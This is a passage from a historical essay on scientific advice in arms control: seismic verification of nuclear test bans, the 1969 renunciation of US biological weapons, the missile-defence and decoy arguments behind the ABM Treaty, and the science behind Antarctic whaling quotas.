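On the larger question of whether monitoring could work, the Soviet optimists were closer to the truth. Richards and Zavales compare Romney's 1959 estimates with what seismologists later accepted:

| Quantity | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide per year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
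| Smallest magnitude a dense network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Nevada explosion that produces magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| Soviet and Chinese earthquakes per year indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |

Each of these errors made a ban look harder to police. Decoupling also proved difficult in practice. American researchers planned a cavity for a blast of just 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig, even though they didn't have to keep the work secret.

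### Twenty inspections, or three

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and asked for roughly twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. Moscow accepted the threshold but not the inspection quota, and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither government realised how unequal the limit would have been. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons. An early hint came in March 1960, when a 660-ton Soviet chemical blast made waves as strong as those expected from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to accept the report without more details.

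American research then weakened the case for so many inspections. By July 1962 seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Washington said it would accept fewer inspections, and after the Cuban missile crisis it proposed 8 to 10, while Khrushchev offered two or three. The Soviet government maintained that inspectors would be spies. The two sides also discussed placing sealed automatic seismometers inside the Soviet Union. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three.

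Kennedy also had to win over the Senate. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. A complete ban would probably have lacked the votes even if Moscow had conceded on inspections. Khrushchev agreed on 2 July to leave underground tests out of the treaty. The American delegation in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete ban. Its only seismologist, Frank Press, tried to meet Soviet colleagues, but his hosts claimed that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

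Accurate seismology in 1963 would have removed most of the need for inspections, the main dispute between the two governments, but it might not have produced a complete ban. The Joint Chiefs, who had attached conditions even to the partial treaty, wanted to continue testing for their own reasons. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that Washington had demanded in 1963, but no ban followed. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades.

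### Reading Soviet bombs with a Nevada formula

In 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for years, but both said they were observing it from 1976. Seismologists could easily detect and identify explosions of that size. They now had to measure them, using a relation of this form:

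magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and the Americans had theirs mainly from Nevada. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs P waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them much better, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. The US government kept its own constants secret, but Richards and Zavales give published values: a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the Soviet site. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1:

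Nevada formula: log₁₀(yield) = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons

Soviet-site formula: log₁₀(yield) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kilotons

The first reading is more than three times the legal limit, and the second is well within measurement error of it.

American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. Even so, once the limit took effect, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the readings needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet bombs. With the published constants, a legal 150-kiloton test would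 still look like about 265 kilotons after half the proper correction.

From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the charge to the inadequate correction and argue that officials exaggerated the remaining uncertainty because they wanted to avoid a complete ban. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading as 150 or lower. Paine had a side in this argument, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned on nuclear testing. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official from the opposite side, described much the same motive in 1988. He wrote that some officials valued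 long discussions of monitoring methods irrelevant to a complete ban because these discussions made such a ban easier to put off.

The treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have let the Americans calibrate their formula. Washington held back from ratifying, partly on the grounds that it could not measure Soviet tests well enough, so it did not receive such data until 1988.

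### Measuring together, 1986–1988

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985, and the Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify a moratorium. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, then invited the Natural Resources Defense Council to put American seismometers beside the test site in Kazakhstan. The first station was working in July 1986. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), when members of the Politburo objected and Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans had already arrived. The stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record during the moratorium, but they mattered because they showed that Moscow would now accept foreign instruments on its territory, an issue in dispute since 1958.

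The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. The method can't measure secret tests because the hole has to be drilled in advance. In 1988 the two governments tried it at each other's test sites in a Joint Verification Experiment. In Nevada, CORRTEX put an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists measured it from a distance at 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit, which was probably true given CORRTEX's margin of error of about 30 per cent, but Soviet tests with slightly high readings had not received the same benefit of the doubt.

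In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of them with recordings from Norway, and all four agreed to within 30 per cent. The next American compliance report, in February 1990, no longer called violations "likely", and that September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. The measurements made the accusation hard to sustain, but relations between the two countries had also improved greatly, and the administration never plainly admitted the error.

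### The comprehensive ban and the return of the big hole

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, after radioactive leaks set off mass protests in Kazakhstan. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium that allowed up to 15 further tests for safety and reliability. The Clinton administration consulted physicists and its weapons laboratories and concluded that it needed none of these tests. Von Hippel, who took part, credits the stations in Kazakhstan with removing verification as an insurmountable obstacle to a ban, but the end of the Cold War surely did more to stop testing.

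The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and Clinton signed it that month. It bans every nuclear explosion and provides for a monitoring network with 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney had proposed. Fifty of the stations send data continuously, and Richards and Zavales expected these fifty to detect events of about magnitude 3.25 and above in Eurasia and North America.

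The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds needed for approval. Opponents argued that other states could cheat with low-yield tests and that America might need to test its ageing weapons. The National Academy of Sciences examined both arguments in a 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It found that the completed monitoring network could detect and identify explosions down to about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across most of the northern hemisphere's land, and that even with decoupling no state could confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. A second report in 2012 found that detection had since improved substantially. Neither report changed the American position. Russia, which had ratified the treaty in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, not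 because of new evidence about detection.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 188 signatories in October 2026 but was not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so. They are the United States, six other nuclear-armed states, Egypt and Iran (von Hippel, 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*). Only North Korea has carried out confirmed tests since 1998. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses whether he meant explosions or missile flights, which his officials did not make clear. Russia made a similar threat. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

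The United States specifically accuses China of setting off a decoupled explosion at the Lop Nur test site in June 2020. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of such tests. NNSA (2026) presents the Chinese test as an established fact. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismometers inconclusive, and stresses that the event was very small. The dispute therefore concerns explosions much smaller than those that worried Eisenhower.

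An on-site inspection might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and it cannot enter into force until the United States and China both ratify it. In October 2026 the Trump administration was instead pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

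## Biological weapons and missile defence, 1967–1972

The disputes over fallout and earthquakes were about whether nuclear tests did harm and whether anyone could detect cheating. In the late 1960s American experts argued instead that biological weapons and missile defences weren't worth having. By 1972 the United States had given up biological weapons and had agreed with the Soviet Union to keep only token defences against ballistic missiles. The experts had a good argument in both cases, but it concerned the weapons' value to the United States, and governments in a different position could reasonably reject it.

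### The 1969 review

Biological weapons use microbes or toxins (poisons made by living things) to attack people, livestock or crops. By 1969 the American military had approved seven agents and could produce 650 tons a month, according to Davis, a former British intelligence specialist, in *Nuclear blindness* (1999).

The Defense Department, which owned the weapons, requested the review. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and the government's public posture. Kissinger responded in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969) by ordering a joint study by the agencies involved.

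In October the National Security Council staff condensed the study into ten pages and listed four options for biological weapons. The country could keep a full arsenal, keep only agents that incapacitate, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last option, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, had submitted a paper recommending much the same.

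Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce lethal biological agents and all other methods of biological warfare, and would limit its research to defensive measures such as immunization. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that his formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also gave US support to a draft treaty that Britain had presented in Geneva that summer.

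### Slow, redundant and cheap

The case against the weapons had three premises, and they do different work.

The effects of biological weapons are slow and unpredictable. Germs take time to make people ill, so a country might not know for days that an enemy had attacked it, and its own germs would then need days to work. The council's staff concluded that retaliation in kind "could not be timely or effective". An attacker also could not be confident of confining the effects, even within a large target area. The agents also decay in storage. Replacing the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year at a cost of $800,000.

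Another premise was that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The staff thought lethal biological agents would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war and found no other clear military use for them. Incapacitating agents might help in a surprise attack on a poor country that could neither defend itself nor retaliate, but only if the United States was willing to use them first.

The premise about cost came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who worked as a consultant to the government's arms control agency in the summer of 1963. At Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows and explained that the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he saw the low cost as a reason against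 the programme. The United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries could not, so it benefited from keeping weapons of mass killing expensive. An American programme that showed other countries how to make cheaper ones would give away that advantage.

That biological weapons were slow and redundant showed only that the United States would lose little by giving them up. Because they were also cheap, it had a reason to want every other country to give them up too. But that was a reason to renounce them only if doing so would make other governments less likely to build them, and nobody had much evidence about that. The council's staff admitted that intelligence on foreign programmes was "very limited".

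The rule is that a state gains from a treaty when pL is greater than C. A state that gives up a worthless weapon loses nothing and saves its upkeep, so C is zero or less. The United States therefore stood to gain even if p, the chance that others would comply, was small. This explains how Nixon could renounce the weapons without waiting for a treaty, and probably also why his government later accepted a treaty with no inspections.

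### What the scientists contributed

The council's private summary, written before the decision, gives the weapons' lack of military value as a reason to drop them. That is better evidence of influence than anything in the baby teeth story. In the same document, the staff also called the political damage from a full arsenal "unacceptable", at a time when many countries were criticizing American use of tear gas in Vietnam. Davis attributes the renunciation to politics, secret intelligence, new technology and the war.

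Meselson's own contribution is harder to judge. He knew Kissinger well from Harvard and wrote papers for him in 1969. That July he also co-chaired a meeting whose participants judged that biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. A month later, the president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, reported this judgement to Kissinger in a letter (Slater, 1969). One of the 29 participants was Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff, who briefed Kissinger in October on the options and the agencies' likely positions. So the scientists had a clear way to get their views to the White House. But in their ten pages the staff only mention that the agents are inexpensive and that almost any industrial nation could make them, without drawing Meselson's conclusion.

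Meselson's influence is easier to see in the smaller decision about toxins. The November announcement had not settled whether it covered them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option to use toxins, Laird wanted to allow chemically synthesized ones, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. In January 1970, Meselson (1970) told Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* that the country would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins the next month.

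Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the only section of the paper that had mattered to Nixon was the one on the president's authority and credibility. That section used a line from a *Washington Post* writer, who had asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Meselson told this story at the age of 94, about a conversation between the president and other men that he had not witnessed, so the details may be wrong. If he is right, a scientist changed a president's policy with an argument about embarrassment rather than with scientific evidence.

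### Would the weapons have worked?

Not all the military evidence supported renunciation. In September and October 1968 American jets released a bacterial toxin over a grid stretching 40 to 50 kilometres downwind at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. *DTC Test 68-50* (2002), a Department of Defense fact sheet, gives the purpose as measuring the area in which the weapon would cause casualties, but it gives no results. The toxin causes fever, vomiting and muscle pain within three to twelve hours and can put soldiers out of action for a week or two. It acts much faster than anthrax or plague and cannot spread from person to person, so the objection that germs are slow and uncontrollable applies only weakly to it.

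Davis maintains that people took Nixon's announcement to mean that the American programme had failed to produce usable weapons, "when in fact the opposite was true". Western governments then cut budgets and closed intelligence desks, and for years they underestimated the threat.

In a letter to a colleague, Meselson (2006) had no doubt that biological weapons could cause casualties over large areas, but he thought their overall value to a country like the United States was negative. The council's staff also accepted that the weapons could cause such casualties, writing that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. The trials therefore do not refute the case for renunciation, except perhaps for the claim that the effects were too unpredictable to plan with. They do make it misleading to call the weapons "useless", since the weapons worked and the United States gave them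 up because it decided it was better off without them.

### The convention and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone until 1971. The British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

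At the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The leadership soon created an organisation called Biopreparat to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Davis estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, with perhaps 15,000 more in military laboratories. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the whole programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest any country has undertaken.

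Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, so the argument that these made biological weapons redundant applied to them almost as much as to the Americans. They reached the opposite conclusion partly because of new science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the most influential Soviet biomedical scientist of the 1970s, saw that genetic engineering might produce microbes that resisted antibiotics and got past the body's defences. This was evidence, or at least a promise, that biological weapons could be useful, and it emerged just after the American review. The advisers also differed. Leitenberg writes that a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and the officials in charge of military industry kept the Soviet programme going. In Washington, by contrast, the defense secretary himself had wanted a review.

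Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped, and American agencies gave them reason to. The FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false information about biological weapons since 1965. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that it might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the deception influenced what the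 programme made but not whether it existed. The Soviet documents that have come to light do not mention the operation.

Accounts also differ on how the Soviet Union intended to use the weapons. Davis wrote in 1999 that it had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads ready before 1985. Leitenberg, who had more documents and interviews, found no evidence of such warheads. He did find evidence of aircraft sprayers and bomblets, but these could not have reached the American mainland apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. If he is right, the Soviet programme was mostly for wars on the Soviet Union's own borders, a use that received little attention in the American review.

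Iraq better fits Meselson's fear of cheap weapons. It had no nuclear weapons and, by its own account, began a biological programme in 1974. By the end of 1990 it had 25 missile warheads ready for biological use.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times in little over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

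Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States pulled out of the negotiations. Meselson blames the American drug makers' association, which opposed factory visits. He says it did not ask the companies first. The head of Merck told him that Merck would have welcomed the visits.

### Ten warheads and ninety decoys

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, announced Sentinel, a thin defence of American cities against the few missiles that China might soon have. The physicist Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, the Nobel laureate who had helped present the theory of muffled underground tests in 1959, replied in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Their article, *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems*, explained how an attacker could defeat such a system with fairly simple equipment.

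A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes and then releases its warhead, which coasts through space for about twenty minutes. The warhead re-enters the atmosphere about a minute before impact. Sentinel was to use long-range interceptors against warheads in space and short-range ones against warheads in the atmosphere. Both types carried nuclear explosives.

During the long coast through space, there is no air to slow light decoys, so a metal-coated balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead and can look the same on radar. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. The defence can wait until the objects reach the atmosphere, where light decoys slow down sharply, but then it has only seconds to fire, and each battery can protect only the area around it.

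Radar blackout occurs when a nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons loose from atoms in the air. These free electrons absorb and bend radar waves, and can make a large region of sky opaque to radar for minutes. The attacker might set off its first warhead to cause a blackout, and the defence's own nuclear interceptors can have the same effect.

Saturation means sending more targets than the defence can engage, and decoys make it cheap. The number of interceptors needed is:

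interceptors = shots per target × warheads × (1 + decoys per warhead)

Suppose an enemy launches 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and the defence cannot tell them apart, so it faces 100 targets. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target, firing one at every target gives a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of stopping all ten warheads. Firing two at every target cuts each warhead's chance of surviving to 1 per cent and raises the chance of stopping all ten to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

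| | Without decoys | With 9 decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 100 |
| Interceptors for one shot each (35% chance of stopping all ten warheads) | 10 | 100 |
| Interceptors for two shots each (90% chance) | 20 | 200 |

The defence has to add 180 interceptors to counter the 90 balloons the attacker has added. The 90 per cent figure is optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that interceptors miss independently of each other. If a blackout blinds the radar that guides them, they will all miss.

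The case against missile defence depended heavily on decoys being indistinguishable from warheads. Supporters answered that radars might learn to tell a balloon from a warhead by small differences in shape or motion. They could also point out that an attacker cannot test its decoys against the defender's secret radars. Opponents could reply that the defender cannot practise against decoys it has never seen and must identify them correctly the first time. A single blast from the nuclear interceptors of the 1960s could destroy several objects close together, but an attacker could counter this by spacing them out.

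### From Glassboro to Moscow

McNamara had already made a related argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. McNamara said that if either country defended itself against missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. Kosygin considered defence moral and thought it was absurd to object to it when the danger came from offensive weapons. The Soviet Union was then building a missile defence around Moscow.

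A missile defence can be futile and still start an arms race, because a rival government that cannot be sure the defence will fail has to plan for the possibility that it works. The United States was already developing missiles with several warheads each, partly in response to the missile defence system around Moscow.

American physicists also tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues. Scientists from the two countries had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, private gatherings on nuclear and other dangers. Jeremy Stone, later the executive director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty on missile defence. The best evidence that this persuaded anyone is a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent in 1983 to the federation, then chaired by von Hippel. They recalled that American physicists had played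 key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defence would be futile and counterproductive. Their letter is stronger evidence than a claim by the Americans themselves would be, but they had reason to be generous, because they wanted American allies against President Ronald Reagan's new missile-defence plan. It is also evidence only that physicists persuaded other physicists, not of what the Politburo thought in 1972. The political scientist Emanuel Adler later described the American arms-control experts as an epistemic community.

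At home, the physicists gained support from residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle, who protested in the winter of 1968–69 against the Army's plan to put Sentinel's nuclear interceptors close to large cities. In March 1969 Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and reoriented it mainly to protect missile silos in the thinly populated northern plains. This met the residents' objection and part of the physicists', because a defence of silos can let some warheads through and still preserve enough missiles to retaliate, while a defence of cities has to stop every one.

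Garwin, Bethe and other scientists kept up their criticism, and many senators repeated it. On 6 August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 tie, with Vice President Spiro Agnew also voting against it. The scientists' technical arguments probably helped turn a routine weapons vote into a very close one.

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed both countries two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Defences that small could not protect either country against an attack by the other.

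Since Glassboro, the Soviet Union had also caught up in nuclear missiles, and this equality made both governments more willing to set limits. The State Department's documentary history of Nixon's defence policy describes the loss of American superiority, a worsening economy and a tightening budget. Nixon's officials also valued Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and they said the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty because it feared that American technology might eventually succeed. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the physicists' account, since a system that Moscow thought was worthless would have had little bargaining value. Both accounts could be partly true if Soviet scientists thought missile defence was futile and Soviet generals were less sure.

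The United States completed its permitted site in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress had it shut within months, though no treaty required this. Legislators had evidently decided that 100 interceptors were not worth their running costs, as the physicists had been telling them. The Soviet Union had the same physics available but thought a thin defence was worth maintaining, and it kept its interceptors around Moscow.

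### How the treaty ended

The technical case against missile defence then helped to protect the treaty. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Garwin discussed the weaknesses of the American proposals with Soviet scientists, who advised their government to respond with cheap countermeasures instead of building its own shield. Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in 1985, and within two years his government had phased out most of its similar programmes. In Washington, a sceptical Congress limited Reagan's programme to research and development and rejected the administration's looser reading of the treaty. The Soviet Union had meanwhile broken the treaty, which allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's edges, by building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. It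 offered to dismantle the radar in 1988.

The politics of missile defence had changed by 2001, although decoys still posed the same physical problem. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that December, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. He did not argue that engineers had solved the decoy problem. His supporters could argue that a modest defence might be enough against a small hostile state, which would have few missiles and crude decoys. Garwin and Bethe had considered a version of that argument in 1968, since Sentinel was a modest defence against a new nuclear power. They thought a country able to build long-range missiles could also build decoys.

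In 2025 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a study of missile defence. It concluded that most of the hard problems, including decoys, would probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years, even for defending against a small North Korean attack.

That January President Donald Trump had ordered work on a national shield, later named Golden Dome, that would also stop Russian and Chinese missiles. Its most ambitious part, interceptors in orbit, would avoid the decoy problem by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads or decoys. But satellites keep moving, so if interceptors were spread evenly around the globe, only about one in 450 would be close enough to a missile at any moment. An interceptor that flies at four kilometres a second and has 150 seconds to reach its target can cover 600 kilometres,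 so it must start from within about 1.1 million of the earth's 510 million square kilometres. Solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner, which shortens the reach further. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, quotes the Physical Society's estimate that stopping one such missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

Wilkins multiplies this by 750 Russian and Chinese missiles and gets 1.2 million interceptors. That is an overestimate unless all the missiles are launched at once from the same area, because different satellites could reach missiles launched from different places or at different times. But the basic imbalance is the same as in the balloon example. An attacker that adds missiles at a single site forces the defence to add many more interceptors, most of which will be over the wrong part of the world.

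The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a blog on federal agencies. The blog reported in early October 2026 that Congress had not yet approved funding for 2027. The programme's stated purpose may be narrowing. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against strikes on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states, a much smaller task than stopping everything Russia or China could launch.

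Frederick Lamb, who chaired the Physical Society's study, has not been persuaded. Lamb and the physicist Laura Grego (2026) published *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that October. The month before, Scoles (2026) had reported in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that defence companies were already seeking to build the interceptors.

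## Whale counts and the 1982 whaling moratorium

The biologists who advised governments on whaling had much less established science to rely on than the physicists who criticized missile defence, because nobody knew how many whales there were or how fast they bred. For about twenty years whaling countries used that uncertainty to put off cuts in their catches. From 1972 their opponents used it to demand a complete halt, and they won the vote in 1982.

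Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority. The commission must base these limits on scientific findings but also consider the interests of the whaling industry. A member that objects to a limit within 90 days is not bound by it, so a whaling state can reject a quota without leaving the treaty.

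### One blue whale or six sei whales

The commission at first set a single limit for the large baleen whales of the Antarctic, which it counted in "blue whale units":

1 unit = 1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpbacks = 6 sei whales

In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt traces the blue whale unit to the 1930s, when whaling companies wanted to limit output to support the price of whale oil. The unit's ratios between species roughly match how much oil each yields. The first limit, 16,000 units a year, came from three government scientists who did not know how many whales were left.

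The season closed for everyone once the combined catch reached the limit, so each fleet raced to take as many units as it could. One blue whale counted as a full unit, while a crew hunting sei whales needed six. Companies also paid their gunners bigger bonuses for bigger whales. When blue whales became scarce, the fleets turned to fin whales, but they could still shoot any blue whale they came across. Blue whales made up 80 to 90 per cent of the units caught in the early 1930s and about a tenth by the late 1950s. A separate limit for each species would have let the commission stop the hunting of blue whales while other whaling continued. Scientists repeatedly suggested separate limits, but the commission called them impractical until 1972.

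### What the independent experts found

In the 1950s the commission's scientific advisers were government appointees who tended to recommend what they thought members would accept. In 1954 they believed a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable but proposed 14,500. The Dutch biologist E. J. Slijper often dissented even from mild warnings, arguing that the evidence was insufficient. This suited the Netherlands, whose only whaling fleet could not stay profitable on a much smaller quota, though Holt sees at most slight circumstantial evidence that Slijper was dishonest. The Netherlands and Norway left the convention in 1959 in a dispute over dividing the quota, and later rejoined.

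In 1960 the members of the International Whaling Commission agreed to appoint three outside experts on animal populations, and promised to bring the catch limit into line with their findings by 31 July 1964. The experts were Douglas Chapman from the United States, Radway Allen from New Zealand and Sidney Holt, a British biologist at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They reported in 1963 that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. They estimated that fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 blue whale units. If whalers stopped catching fin whales after one more season, the stock would recover in about 11 years and could then support a catch of 20,000 a year. If they continued to take more than 5,000 a year, the stock would be nearly extinct in 10 to 20 years.

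The commission responded by lowering the limit from 15,000 units to 10,000. In 1964, with the deadline a month away, the United States and Australia proposed cutting it in stages to 2,000. All four countries then whaling in the Antarctic voted against this, other members refused to accept a much higher figure, and the meeting ended with no limit. Johan Ruud, the Norwegian chairman of the Scientific Committee, resigned in 1965 because the commission kept ignoring its advice. The limit did not come within the scientists' estimate of the sustainable catch until 1966, by then 3,000 to 3,500 units for fin and sei whales together. The commission chose 3,500, although the scientists had asked for less than 3,000 so that fin whales could begin to recover.

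| Season | Limit (units) | Reported catch (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963–64 | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1965–66 | 4,500 | 4,089 |
| 1966–67 | 3,500 | 3,511 |
| 1967–68 | 3,200 | 2,804 |
| 1969–70 | 2,700 | 2,471 |

The fleets caught less than most of these limits allowed, which suggests that the shortage of whales reduced catches more than the experts did. The experts did have some influence. Their figures gave the non-whaling members a specific limit to insist on, and in 1966–67 the fleets filled their quota, so by then the limit was probably restricting their catch.

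### How a safe quota empties the sea

A stock of whales can sustain a catch equal to its natural growth. A simple formula for that growth is

sustainable yield = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the number of whales now, K is the number before whaling began, and r is the rate at which a small population grows when food is plentiful. The last term shrinks as the stock approaches K, because crowded whales compete for food and raise fewer young. Yield is greatest when N is half of K.

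Suppose scientists estimate that a stock is at exactly that point and the commission sets the quota to match, but N and r are both somewhat lower than estimated. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Whales before whaling (K) | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Whales now (N) | 200,000 | 140,000 |
| Growth rate (r) | 5% | 4% |
| Sustainable yield per year | 5,000 | 3,640 |

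With a quota of 5,000, the stock loses 1,360 whales in the first year. The annual loss then grows, because a smaller stock produces fewer young. The stock halves in a little under 40 years and disappears in under 60. In the first ten years it falls by only about a tenth, which is hard to notice when the count may be wrong by a third.

In 1971, most of the International Whaling Commission's scientists estimated the sustainable yield of Antarctic fin whales at 1,100 units, while the Japanese scientists estimated it at 1,950 to 2,300. Biologists had also found in the 1960s that their method of reading a whale's age from its waxy ear plug made fin and blue whales seem half as old as they were.

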